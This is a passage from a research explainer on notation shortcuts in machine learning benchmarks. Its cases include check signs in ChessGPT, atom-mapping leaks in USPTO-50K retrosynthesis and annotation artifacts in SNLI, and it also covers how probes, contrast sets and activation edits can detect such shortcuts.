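| On every document for the first 90% of training, then on none | 56.7 |

Always showing the addresses lowered the model's score by 5.4 points, while leaving them out of a tenth of the training more than made up for the loss. The last row resembles what the Oxford team did, since the model trains with the marker and then briefly without it. Gao and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference between the last two rows may not mean much. An address isn't redundant in the way a plus sign is, because readers can't always tell from a document's text where it came from.

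Leaving a marker out of half the training data doesn't always prevent harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar of each string, giving 32 combinations. In some training sets, half the strings began with symbols indicating these choices and the other half with neutral masks. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, preceded by masks, and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

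| Choices stated in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 | Correct after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 82% |

Given a five-symbol prompt, the model trained with full information never produced a correct string, while the model trained without it usually did. Linear probes on models trained with three or five of the choices stated identified the rules from five symbols at about chance level. With longer prompts, the differences mostly disappeared. Average loss on text without the extra symbols was about the same for all the models, so it did not reveal the problem.

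Higuchi and colleagues trained their models to read the symbols that stated the rules, but never to predict them. ChessGPT has to predict each plus sign before reading it, so it gets practice at detecting check. That practice, which Higuchi's models didn't get for their grammars, may protect ChessGPT from such a severe failure. But Gao and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training a model to predict the web addresses made it slightly worse at other tasks, so predicting a marker isn't always useful practice.

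## Where else have conventions of writing given away the answer?

In chemistry, the atom numbering in a widely used dataset gave models a strong hint about the answers. When the developers of one leading model removed the hint, the model's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Researchers have found similar hints in tests of language understanding, program security and logic, though not all of them work like the plus sign in chess.

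### Predicting the ingredients of a molecule

Chemists who want to make a molecule often work backwards, asking which simpler molecules could react to form it. This is called *retrosynthesis*. In the single-step version, a model receives the product of one reaction and predicts the reactants, the molecules that went into it. A planning program can repeat this step until it reaches chemicals that can be bought.

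Many of these models read molecules as text, in a notation called SMILES. It represents each atom with one or two letters and usually omits the hydrogens, so ethanol is "CCO". The same molecule can have several spellings, such as "CN" and "NC" for methylamine, so chemistry software converts molecules to a *canonical* form, one standard spelling for each.

The usual test is USPTO-50K, a set of 50,000 reactions from US patents. Researchers report top-1 accuracy, the share of products for which the model's first suggestion matches the reactants in the patent.

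The dataset also gives the atoms *atom-mapping numbers*. Each atom in the product has the same number as the atom it came from in the reactants. With these numbers, a program can compare the two sides of a reaction and find the *reaction centre*, the atoms where something changed. Models need this information as a training label, but it shouldn't be in their input. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* that nobody can assign the numbers without knowing both the product and the reactants, and in retrosynthesis the reactants are the answer.

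In one prompt from *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), the text of the product starts with a carbon atom, written "[C:1]", and the seventh atom is a nitrogen, written "[NH:7]". The number after the colon is the mapping number. The reaction in the patent joined these two atoms, so a model working backwards has to cut the bond between atom 1, the first in the text, and atom 7.

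### Why atom number 1 mattered

This happens far too often to be chance. Somnath, Bunne and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction*, report that the atom numbered 1 takes part in the reaction in about 75% of cases. Only 6.3% of product atoms change their connections at all, so choosing atom 1 works roughly twelve times as often as choosing an atom at random. (The comparison is only approximate, because the 75% also includes atoms that merely gain or lose a hydrogen.)

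A model can use this pattern without being given the numbers. If a program lists the atoms in an order that follows the numbering, an atom's position in the list provides the same hint. Somnath and colleagues warn that any method that depends on the position of an atom or bond can use it, unless someone first puts the product into canonical form.

Even putting molecules into canonical form can fail to remove the hint. RDKit, the toolkit many of these projects use, orders atoms differently depending on whether the mapping numbers are present. If a researcher puts the molecules into canonical form and deletes the numbers afterwards, the text looks clean, but the order of the atoms can still reveal the answer. Maziarz and colleagues blame RDKit's unexpected behaviour for several flawed results on USPTO-50K.

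### RetroXpert before and after the correction

In *RetroXpert*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) split the task between two networks. One predicts which bonds to cut, and the other turns the resulting fragments into complete reactants. They wrote that all their reactions were in canonical SMILES and reported much better results than any earlier method.

They later reported that the leak had affected those results and posted new ones in their code repository. *RetroComposer* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with the same first author, gives the updated figures.

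| Top-1 accuracy on USPTO-50K | Without the reaction class | With the reaction class |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, as cited in the RetroXpert paper | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| RetroXpert, first version | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| RetroXpert, corrected | 50.4% | 62.1% |

The correction turned a lead of 12.9 points into a deficit of 2.2. Some of the change could come from other revisions to the code, but the developers named the leak as a cause.

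The last column shows results for models that also receive the reaction class, one of ten broad types such as oxidation or the removal of a protecting group. RetroXpert lost 8.3 points with the class and 15.1 without it, probably because the class already rules out many places where the reaction could have happened, so the numbering added less information.

The leak also made models trained without it look worse by comparison. Somnath and colleagues removed the shortcut before training their own model, GraphRetro, which scored 53.7% when it wasn't given the reaction class. That is 3.3 points above RetroXpert's corrected score but 11.8 points below its original one.

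Another model, G2G, may have had the same problem. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2022) say in *SemiRetro* that it "may leak the atomic order information". They chose GraphRetro as the fairer baseline, even though G2G had found the reaction centre more often (75.8% of the time, against 70.8%) when neither model was given the reaction class. They suspect a leak but don't demonstrate one, and they give no corrected score for G2G. Its original overall accuracy of 48.9% still appears in comparisons published in 2026.

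### How much can the order of atoms give away?

A more recent experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately put an atom from the reaction centre first. In training they take this atom from the atom mapping, and in normal use a separate network predicts it from the product. They also tested the method with the true atom first to find the method's upper limit.

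With the true atom first, the model got 71.0% of USPTO-50K right. A version given no information about the atoms' positions got 50.4%. Not all of the 20.6-point difference comes from the hint, because the second version also couldn't distinguish real atoms from the blank placeholders at the end of the list, which stand for atoms missing from the product.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the correct first atom with a random one in a growing share of cases. The special order did better than a standard one as long as the first atom was right more than about 35% to 40% of the time, and its advantage was over ten points when the atom was right 70% of the time. The accidental hint in USPTO-50K was right about 75% of the time, so RetroXpert's loss of 15 points is about what one might expect, although the two models work differently.

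Leaving the mapping numbers in the input can also help. In *RxnNano*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small language model with the numbers, which had a top-1 score of 75.1%, and another without them, which scored 69.8%. The paper's headline claim of a 23.5% improvement compares the version with the numbers to an earlier model's 60.8%. The version without them improves on that model by 14.8%, which is the relevant figure for a chemist who has only the product.

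Li and colleagues recognize the danger and shuffle the numbers during training so that "1" has no special meaning. But shuffling doesn't change the order in which the text lists the atoms, or which atoms have a number. They say in one place that they number every atom, and in another that they number only the atoms whose bonds change. If they numbered only those atoms, the numbers would mark the reaction centre whatever their values. The 5.3-point difference between the versions might also have other causes, since each was trained separately.

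### Removing the hint

To fix this, Maziarz and colleagues recommend deleting the mapping numbers from the input and only then putting the molecule into canonical form again.

Training still needs a mapping, so Somnath and colleagues create a new one. They clear the old numbers, write the product in canonical form, and number its atoms in that order. Then they match the old product to the new one and renumber the reactant atoms to match. As a check, they count the changes between products and reactants before and after the renumbering. *MARS* (2022) describes the same fix and uses RetroXpert's corrected results, so the problem was fairly well known by then.

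Practice still varies in 2026. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (2026) removes the original mapping and standardizes the products before testing language models, but the prompt with carbon 1 and nitrogen 7 leaves the numbers in. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) adds the instruction "Ignore atom mapping numbers in your analysis" to its prompt. This is a weak safeguard, because a model can't easily ignore the order of the text it reads, and deleting the numbers would take a line of code.

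The presence of mapping numbers in a prompt doesn't prove that a model used them. In the example with carbon 1 and nitrogen 7, two models answered and both cut the correct bond, but only one matched the patent. The other proposed trifluoroacetic acid as a reactant where the patent used the related anhydride, and it couldn't have determined which to choose from the numbers on the product.

### A leak tells even an expert something new

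Unlike the plus sign in chess, the mapping numbers aren't redundant. A molecule can often be made in several ways, and the patent records only one or a few of them. The numbers reveal something about which one the patent used, which can't be worked out from chemical knowledge alone.

Let *P* be the product, *R* the reactants in the patent, and *A* an annotation such as the numbering. The information that *A* gives about the answer, to someone who already knows everything that *P* implies, is

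I(A; R | P) = H(R | P) − H(R | P, A).

This is zero if *A* depends only on *P*, as a canonical order does, but it can be positive if someone used *R* to produce *A*.

Suppose a product has two bonds that chemists would cut equally often, and the patent used one of them. Even a perfect chemist would pick the right one only half the time. But if atom 1 is at the correct bond 75% of the time and at the other bond otherwise, the chemist can be right 75% of the time by choosing the bond at atom 1. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the numbering leaks 0.19 bits.

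Wang and colleagues' results on USPTO-Full, a set of about a million reactions, show the difference. Their largest model got 50.4% right with the atoms in canonical order and 51.2% with a predicted reaction-centre atom first. The predicted atom is redundant because it is derived from the product alone, and it added only 0.8 points. With the true atom first, accuracy was 63.4%. Nearly all of that 13-point gain therefore depended on information that nobody has when planning a synthesis.

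The reaction class also gives away part of the answer, though openly. Giving it to the corrected RetroXpert raised accuracy by 11.7 points, less than the 15.1 points the model lost when it was corrected. Maziarz and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on results without the class, because it isn't available to a program planning a whole synthesis. A chemist who wants a particular kind of reaction could reasonably specify its class, but is unlikely to want the same class at every step.

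### Habits of the people who write the questions

In language tests, the hints have mostly come from people's wording. *Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sentences workers wrote for the SNLI dataset often gave away their own labels. Workers who had to contradict a caption tended to use words such as "nobody" and "never". When they had to write a sentence that followed from the caption, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". A simple classifier that saw only the workers' sentences chose the right label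 about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. It got about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts. Three leading models of the time scored around 14 or 15 points lower on the SNLI questions that this classifier got wrong than on the whole SNLI test.

A year later, Niven and Kao reported a more extreme case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. The test gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

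BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, reached 77% on this test, only about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao noticed that when the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, that assumption was right 61% of the time. They then added a copy of every question with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption the right one. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the argument works only if the other search engines redirect to it. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so a model could no longer predict the answer from an assumption's wording alone. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where chance is 50%.

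Newer tests can have the same weakness as SNLI. In 2024, *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger) gave four large language models the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. The models may not have used the same kind of shortcut, because a capable model can sometimes infer the question from the options.

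### Finding security flaws by counting words

Code has conventions too. Many researchers have trained models to decide whether a single function contains a security flaw. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024), Risse and Böhme note that such models had reached accuracies of up to 70%. But the best of them couldn't tell a flawed function from the same function after a programmer had fixed it. The models also relied on features unrelated to security, and their scores could drop when the code was changed in ways that didn't affect its behaviour.

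In 2025, Risse, Liu and Böhme raised a more basic objection in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that, in almost all cases, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. For example, a function that copies text without checking its length may be safe if every part of the program that calls it checks the length first, and dangerous otherwise. Yet models scored well on these datasets, and so did a simple method that used only how often each word appeared in the function.

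That result is harder to explain away than a drop in accuracy on altered text. When ChessGPT fails without the plus sign, the unfamiliar notation might be the cause, but here the researchers didn't alter anything. If the input doesn't contain enough information to apply the underlying rule, a high score must come from something else, such as the style of the projects or programmers that the flawed functions came from.

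### When logic itself supplies the hint

Hints can also arise without any human habits. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in 2022 in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They generated small logic puzzles, each with facts, if-then rules and a statement, and trained BERT to say whether the statement could be proved. They also worked out a set of weights that lets a network of BERT's design solve all of these puzzles.

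After training, BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles from the same generator. It did much worse on puzzles from a different generator, even though they used the same kinds of facts and rules. It had learned statistical patterns instead of the logic. For example, a puzzle with more rules offers more ways to prove a statement, so the number of rules is evidence about the answer.

The number of rules predicts the answer because of how logic works, not because of a mistake in the data, and this pattern will appear in almost any natural way of generating such puzzles. Zhang and colleagues removed it by balancing the data, which helped. But there are many such patterns, and they concluded that removing all of them at once isn't feasible.

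### Which hints would still be there in use?

The table sorts these cases by where the hint came from. The perfect reasoner in the third column is one that can draw every conclusion that follows from the rest of the input.

| Hint | Origin | Would it help a perfect reasoner? | Would it be there in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+" after a checking move | Computed from the moves | No | If the writer includes it |
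| Reaction class | Computed from the answer | Yes | Only if a chemist chooses one |
| Atom-mapping numbers, and atom order that depends on them | Numbering that depends on the answer | Yes | No |
| "Nobody" in a contradiction, "not" in an assumption | Habits of the writers | No, if the sentences settle the label | The words would, but the pattern might not |
| Word counts in a function | Habits of programmers and the choice of examples | Yes, when the function alone doesn't settle the label | The words would, but the pattern might not |
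| Number of rules in a puzzle | Logic and the way the puzzles were generated | No | Yes, but its link to the answer can change |

The brake light that misled the driving network also belongs in the reaction class, because the driver's decision to brake, which is the answer the network had to predict, turns on the light.

Whether a mark leaks the answer also depends on what the model has to predict. If a researcher gives a chess model the text up to "Nx" and asks for the landing square, the "x" reveals that the square holds an enemy piece. When the model writes the whole move, it has to predict the "x" too, so the mark leaks nothing.

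## How can a notation shortcut be detected?

Researchers can look for a notation shortcut in the training data, the model's predictions or its internal activations. The data can show only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to test the model, and many of the usual tests give misleading results when the marker is never wrong.

### Looking for markers in the data

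The first step is to list the symbols that the rest of the text determines. In chess, a program that knows the rules can do this by deleting one kind of symbol at a time from a large set of games and trying to restore it. It can restore every check sign and move number, but not the letter that shows which of two knights moved.

Few other fields have such a program. In fields without one, a researcher can train a model to predict the suspected marker from the text before it. The model's average loss on new text, in bits, is an upper estimate of the marker's conditional entropy, so a loss near zero means the marker is redundant. A high loss doesn't show whether the marker is redundant, because the model may have failed to learn the rule.

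The next step is to measure how well a model can predict the answer from the suspected cue alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard method, a *partial-input test*. The researcher cuts every training and test example down to the same part of the input, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. The classifier that labelled SNLI sentences without seeing the captions was one such test. For check, the input would be only the character after the last move, and the new model would get every position right.

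That result would describe the games, not ChessGPT. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists but doesn't show that models use it. A model that gets the full input could ignore the cue. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger asked in 2022 whether full-input models use such cues in language inference, and proposed testing this by altering the models' inputs.

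If the partial-input model fails, that proves even less. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which they split each label into two code words and put one in each sentence. Code word A with B meant that the second sentence followed from the first, and A with F meant a contradiction. Neither code word revealed the label by itself, so a model given only one sentence couldn't use the code, but a model given both could get every answer right without understanding them.

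The original SNLI has hidden patterns of this kind too. A classifier based on BERT labeled 70.1% of examples correctly from the second sentence alone, and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the caption. For example, adding "camera" to "The young boy is crying" led the classifier to correctly choose "contradiction", probably because children near cameras tend to smile in the training captions. With the extra noun, the classifier solved 15% of the examples that would have counted as hard in a test of the second sentence alone.

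### Screening every word at once

A partial-input test requires researchers to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, but *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical test that can screen a dataset's whole vocabulary. It rests on the strong assumption that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the answer. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but "hardly amazing" is not praise.

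If there are three equally common labels, each word should then appear with each label a third of the time. Suppose a word occurs *n* times and a share p̂ of those examples have a certain label. With p₀ as the expected share, the test computes

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

which is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a few will have large values by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this, which raises the threshold to a *z* of about 5.

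For example, a word that occurs 900 times, 40% of them in contradictions, has a *z* of 4.2 and falls below the threshold. If it occurs 3,600 times with the same 40%, *z* is 8.5. Collecting more data in the same way therefore exposes more of these imbalances without removing them. Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words in SNLI than earlier searches, which were limited to extreme imbalances.

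They also checked whether a model trained on SNLI had picked up these slight imbalances. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model one word at a time. On average, the model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

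The test would flag the plus sign even in a small sample. If 7% of positions are checks and a researcher looks at only 100 plus signs, all of them after checks, *z* is 36. But the test would flag a legitimate regularity just as easily, as Gardner and colleagues concede with an example from grammar. A phrase beginning with "of" can belong to the verb "have" only in archaic or odd English, so they don't count the nearly perfect link between that pair of words and the grammatical analysis as an artifact.

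*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects to the test's underlying assumption, which treats all correlations between words and labels alike. In the causal tradition, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. Joshi and colleagues add that when the label depends on a feature, it's wrong to require that the feature be uninformative or that predictions stay the same when it changes. The plus sign isn't such a feature, so a model that followed only the rules of chess would make the same move with or without it.

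### Four ways to change the sign

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test on a model's outputs. An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, and a *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should reverse it. Deleting the plus sign is an invariance test, and it's the only one that the student teams ran on the original ChessGPT's replies to check. Deletion alone can't distinguish a model that misses the check from one that believes the notation, but three other changes would help:

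- Replace the sign with a neutral symbol, one that is equally likely to follow checks and other moves.
- Leave the sign in the text but stop the model from attending to it when it predicts the reply.
- Insert a false sign after a move that doesn't give check.

In each case, the tester should change only the last sign before the reply, so the rest of the game stays in familiar notation.

Each change requires three measurements. The first two, also used in the deletion tests, are legal-move accuracy and the same-move rate, which is how often the model's move stays the same after the change. The third is the total probability the model gives to legal moves, which Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) call legal move probability mass in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. It can reveal a loss of confidence even when the model's first choice hasn't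 changed.

Davis and colleagues compute this token by token, adding up the probability of every token that could be part of a legal move. That would overestimate the probability of a legal move for a model like ChessGPT that writes single characters. In the queen check on h4, the legal replies are Ke2 and g3. Suppose the model gives "K" a probability of 50% and then "e2" 60%, and gives "g" 30% and then "3" 70%. The first characters add up to 80%, but the two legal moves together have a probability of only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51%. The other 29 percentage points go to illegal moves such as Kf2 and g4.

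The earlier discussion left three explanations of ChessGPT's illegal moves. They predict different results:

| Change to the last sign | Never learned check | Detects it once, then reads only the sign | Detects it, but the missing sign overrules it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted after a check | Legal as often as luck allows | Legal as often as luck allows | Legal somewhat more often than luck allows |
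| Replaced by a neutral symbol | Legal as often as luck allows | Legal as often as luck allows | Nearly always legal |
| Hidden from attention | Legal as often as luck allows | Legal as often as luck allows | Legal more often than after deletion |
| Inserted where there is no check | Many moves change, but most stay legal | Many moves change, but most stay legal | Many moves change, but most stay legal |

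For the first three changes, the total probability the model gives to legal moves should rise and fall with legal-move accuracy. The same-move rate should be low wherever the model no longer represents the check, and close to normal if a neutral symbol lets it use what it has computed from the pieces.

Legal-move accuracy is nearly useless for measuring the effect of a false check sign. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nc3 Qh4, White isn't in check. If someone adds a false plus sign and the model relies on it, the model may reply Ke2 or g3, the only answers to the real check in the other game. Both moves are also legal here, so the change shows up only in the same-move rate or in how often the model moves its king. Even then, a false sign can't distinguish between the explanations, because the sign was always right in training and a model that detects attacks may still rely on it. It can measure how much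 the sign affects the model's choice when there is no attack to answer.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* gives a general reason to measure both accuracy and agreement. It tests models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. The test moves one cue in the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. But a model may depend on the cue without following it to its new place, and only a drop in accuracy reveals that. Similarly, a false plus sign could make a chess model less accurate without making it play as if it were in check.

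The two new conditions for real checks are harder to set up than deletion. ChessGPT has no neutral symbol, and fine-tuning it to process one would produce a different model. The tester can hide the sign without retraining by setting the attention from all later characters to the sign to zero in every layer. All later characters have to be included because the space and the move number could otherwise copy the sign and pass it on to the last full stop. Hiding the sign also hides anything else the model has stored at that point in the text, perhaps including information it has computed about whether the move gives check. If so, the test could wrongly suggest that the model doesn't detect checks.

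### Pairs of games and second notations

A sensitivity test can separate the first two explanations by using pairs of examples that differ slightly but have different answers. Researchers call a collection of such examples a *contrast set*. Changing only the sign can't separate the two explanations, because under both the model's reply depends only on the sign.

The games 1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4 and 1.e4 e5 2.Nc3 Qh4 form such a pair. The tester cuts off each text right after "Qh4" and looks at the probability that the model gives to "+" as the next character. The model can't use the sign, because it hasn't appeared yet, and both texts are ordinary PGN, so unfamiliar notation can't explain a failure. If the model predicts "+" in both games, it is probably reacting to the queen's move to h4. Testing a few thousand pairs from the middle of new games would show how many checks the model misses and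 how many it predicts where there are none.

Contrast sets can introduce shortcuts of their own. Gardner and colleagues analysed edits that researchers had made to two datasets in 2020. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, and almost all the suspicious links between words and answers disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the links stayed about as strong as before. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend edits that change the answer about half the time, whichever words they change. In chess, "f4" would predict the check sign if every game with f4 ended in a check and no other game did, so the set also needs games in which the f-pawn moves but something else blocks the diagonal.

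Pairs of similar positions could supply the chance baseline that both student teams lacked. For each position with the king in check, the tester would find one that is as similar as possible but has a piece shielding the king. The share of the model's moves in the shielded positions that would also have answered the check in the original ones estimates how often the model would get out of check by chance.

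Another option is to write the same game in a second notation. A model trained equally on PGN and UCI should predict legal moves about as accurately in both. Lower accuracy in UCI wouldn't prove that the model had relied on the plus sign, because UCI also omits piece letters and capture signs. A better test removes one kind of mark at a time and compares accuracy in positions with and without check at each step. If removing only the plus sign lowers accuracy in positions with check but not in others, unfamiliar notation in general is a less likely explanation. The full test won't work on ChessGPT because it was trained only on PGN.

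### Why a perfect probe may have found only the sign

In correct PGN, the labels "check" and "sign" always match, so a probe trained on one is the same as a probe trained on the other. The perfect scores for check therefore can't show which of the two a probe or SAE feature detects.

The remedy is to test the probe or feature where the sign and the attack come apart.

| Text before White's reply | Feature for the sign | Feature for the attack | Feature that needs both |
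|---|---|---|---|
| Check with its sign | On | On | On |
| No check and no sign | Off | Off | Off |
| Check without its sign | Off | On | Off |
| False sign without a check | On | Off | Off |

In Kutasov and Steinberg's deletion test, which covers the third row, their 30 features almost never activated, so they don't respond to attacks alone. The features that respond only to checks from a knight, or only from one side, probably need both the sign and the right attacker. Kutasov and Steinberg didn't try false signs, which would test this. A feature might also represent the model's overall conclusion about whether there is a check, and stay off because the missing sign outweighed the evidence from the pieces.

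A second remedy is to read the activations earlier, at the "4" of "Qh4", before the check sign is in the input. A probe that separates checks from other moves at that point must be using the moves. That would confirm that ChessGPT detects check when it has to write the sign, but not that it still uses the result when it predicts the reply.

Probes for the board have a milder version of this problem. "Qh4" states which piece moved and where it landed, so a probe can get that square right if the model merely remembers its recent text. UCI doesn't name the piece. Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 94 million Lichess games in UCI, and their best probes classified 95% of squares correctly, compared with 78% for probes given only the model's input vectors. Balogh and Jelasity trained UCI models on the same 16 million games as ChessGPT and got 97% with ordinary next-token training.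 Accuracy fell to 92% when they excluded squares that the probe correctly called empty. So chess models can track most pieces without the letters, though the usual figure overstates their accuracy because empty squares are easy to classify.

### Editing the board inside the model

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its activations, researchers change those activations and observe how the model behaves. Karvonen removed a piece from ChessGPT's internal representation of the board, and this experiment is the best evidence that the model uses its representation of the pieces to choose moves.

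Davis and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on their UCI model. In each of about 498,000 cases, they edited out the piece that the model predicted would move, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

| Edit | Probability on legal moves, board without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Direction from a linear probe | 89% |
| Direction from an SAE | Only slightly above 41% |

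The model puts about 60% of its probability on its top move, which becomes impossible when the piece disappears. Most of the rest goes to moves that remain legal, so the 41% without any edit isn't a sign of partial success.

Edits can change a model's behaviour just by disturbing it, so Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe's direction. The model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors, but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's direction. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

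Davis and colleagues think the SAE edits failed because nothing in an SAE's training requires its features to correspond to single pieces or squares. The failure matters for the check features because a feature that identifies a fact well may still work poorly for changing it. Kutasov and Steinberg's edits weren't necessarily meaningless, since turning up their 30 features did make king moves more likely.

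In Davis and colleagues' model, linear probes recovered the board state most accurately at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. By the later layers, the model had apparently already used the positions of the pieces, so changing them came too late. A researcher who edited the layer where the probe was most accurate, or a later one, could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the information.

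This may explain much of a disagreement over board probes. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes recover have no causal role in most of their models' predictions. Their probes read only the last layer, where the changes that would have improved the probe's answer were almost unrelated to those that would have improved the model's next move. They also trained some models to output the board and predict moves at the same time. With enough data, those models output the board almost perfectly but were hardly any better at following the rules.

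Depth doesn't explain that last result as easily. Balogh and Jelasity also had an opponent choose moves that would make the probe misread the board. When their models made an illegal move in these games, it was usually illegal even on the board that the probe recovered. For the model with ordinary training on Lichess games, only 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the probe reads a copy of the board that the model doesn't use. Alternatively, the model may represent the pieces' positions correctly but misapply a rule, for instance by failing to detect an attack on the king, and ChessGPT could have this same fault.

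Board edits could test for a notation shortcut directly. In the game where White has played 2.Nc3, the pawn on f2 shields the king. When the text reaches "Qh4", the researcher removes that pawn from ChessGPT's internal representation of the board and leaves the text unchanged. If ChessGPT then predicts a plus sign, it must be computing the check from that representation. The notation in the text remains correct, with no plus sign missing. Karvonen's board edits tested only whether moves were legal, and Davis and colleagues' model has no plus sign to predict.

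If the edit had no effect, the result would be less clear, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong layer, or a probe that works at the full stop might not work at the "4".

### Does the model act as if there were one board?

Another approach is to test whether the model's predictions fit a single, consistent state of the world, without looking at its activations. The games 1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4+ and 1.f4 e5 2.e4 Qh4+ reach the same position through different move orders. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both.

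Davis and colleagues found some evidence of this inside their model. Its activations were more alike for two games that reached the same position than for two games in general, and the difference grew with depth. But positions that recur often in a collection of games come mostly from openings, where different routes to the same position share many moves. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the overlap in the text.

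*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into two tests. *Compression* measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. *Distinction* checks whether it finds the continuations possible in one state but not another. The tests use whole continuations because the next move alone may reveal very little about the state.

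One simple example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move whenever no column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, more than 99% of states have no full column. A program can therefore have a high legal-move rate without using any information about the board.

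For a harder test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on lists of turns for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models had to predict the next turn, given the start, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on a map with altered distances, and one from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Pairs with the same state treated alike | True differences between states found | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
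|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The models trained on shortest routes almost always gave valid directions until someone forced them off course. Linear probes also recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time, so the usual tests of outputs and internal states didn't predict this failure. The random-walk model did much better, probably because it had seen the streets in many more combinations, but it still failed to treat half of the matching pairs as equivalent.

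These tests can miss a model's reliance on markers. Every correct PGN text that ends in a check ends with a plus sign, whatever the route, so a model that relies on the sign can allow the same replies after both routes to the queen check and pass. Comparing "Qh4+" with "Qh4" in the same game is more useful, since both describe the same board. Deleting the marker in this way is in effect a compression test, but Vafa and colleagues define their tests only for valid sequences, and in strict PGN the text without the plus sign isn't valid.

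Language models give every continuation some probability, so the tests need a threshold below which a continuation counts as forbidden. Vafa and colleagues use 1% per token and report results for other values, but Balogh and Jelasity consider any such threshold arbitrary. They also object that the tests apply only to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a limit that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

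A model trained on human games gives low probability both to illegal moves and to legal moves that nobody would play, so a probability threshold can't separate them. Two routes to the same position may also justify different predictions. If one route is more popular with beginners, a model that tracks the board perfectly should still predict weaker replies after it. Karvonen found that a probe on a chess model's activations could distinguish weak players from strong ones 89% of the time, compared with 66% for a probe on an untrained network.

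### Testing what the model learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid the threshold by testing how a model learns a new task. They fine-tune it on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the true state, and check how it answers new inputs after each one. If the model relies on that state, its answers should match for inputs that share a state and often differ for inputs that don't.

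Researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, and it did so almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical. The search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

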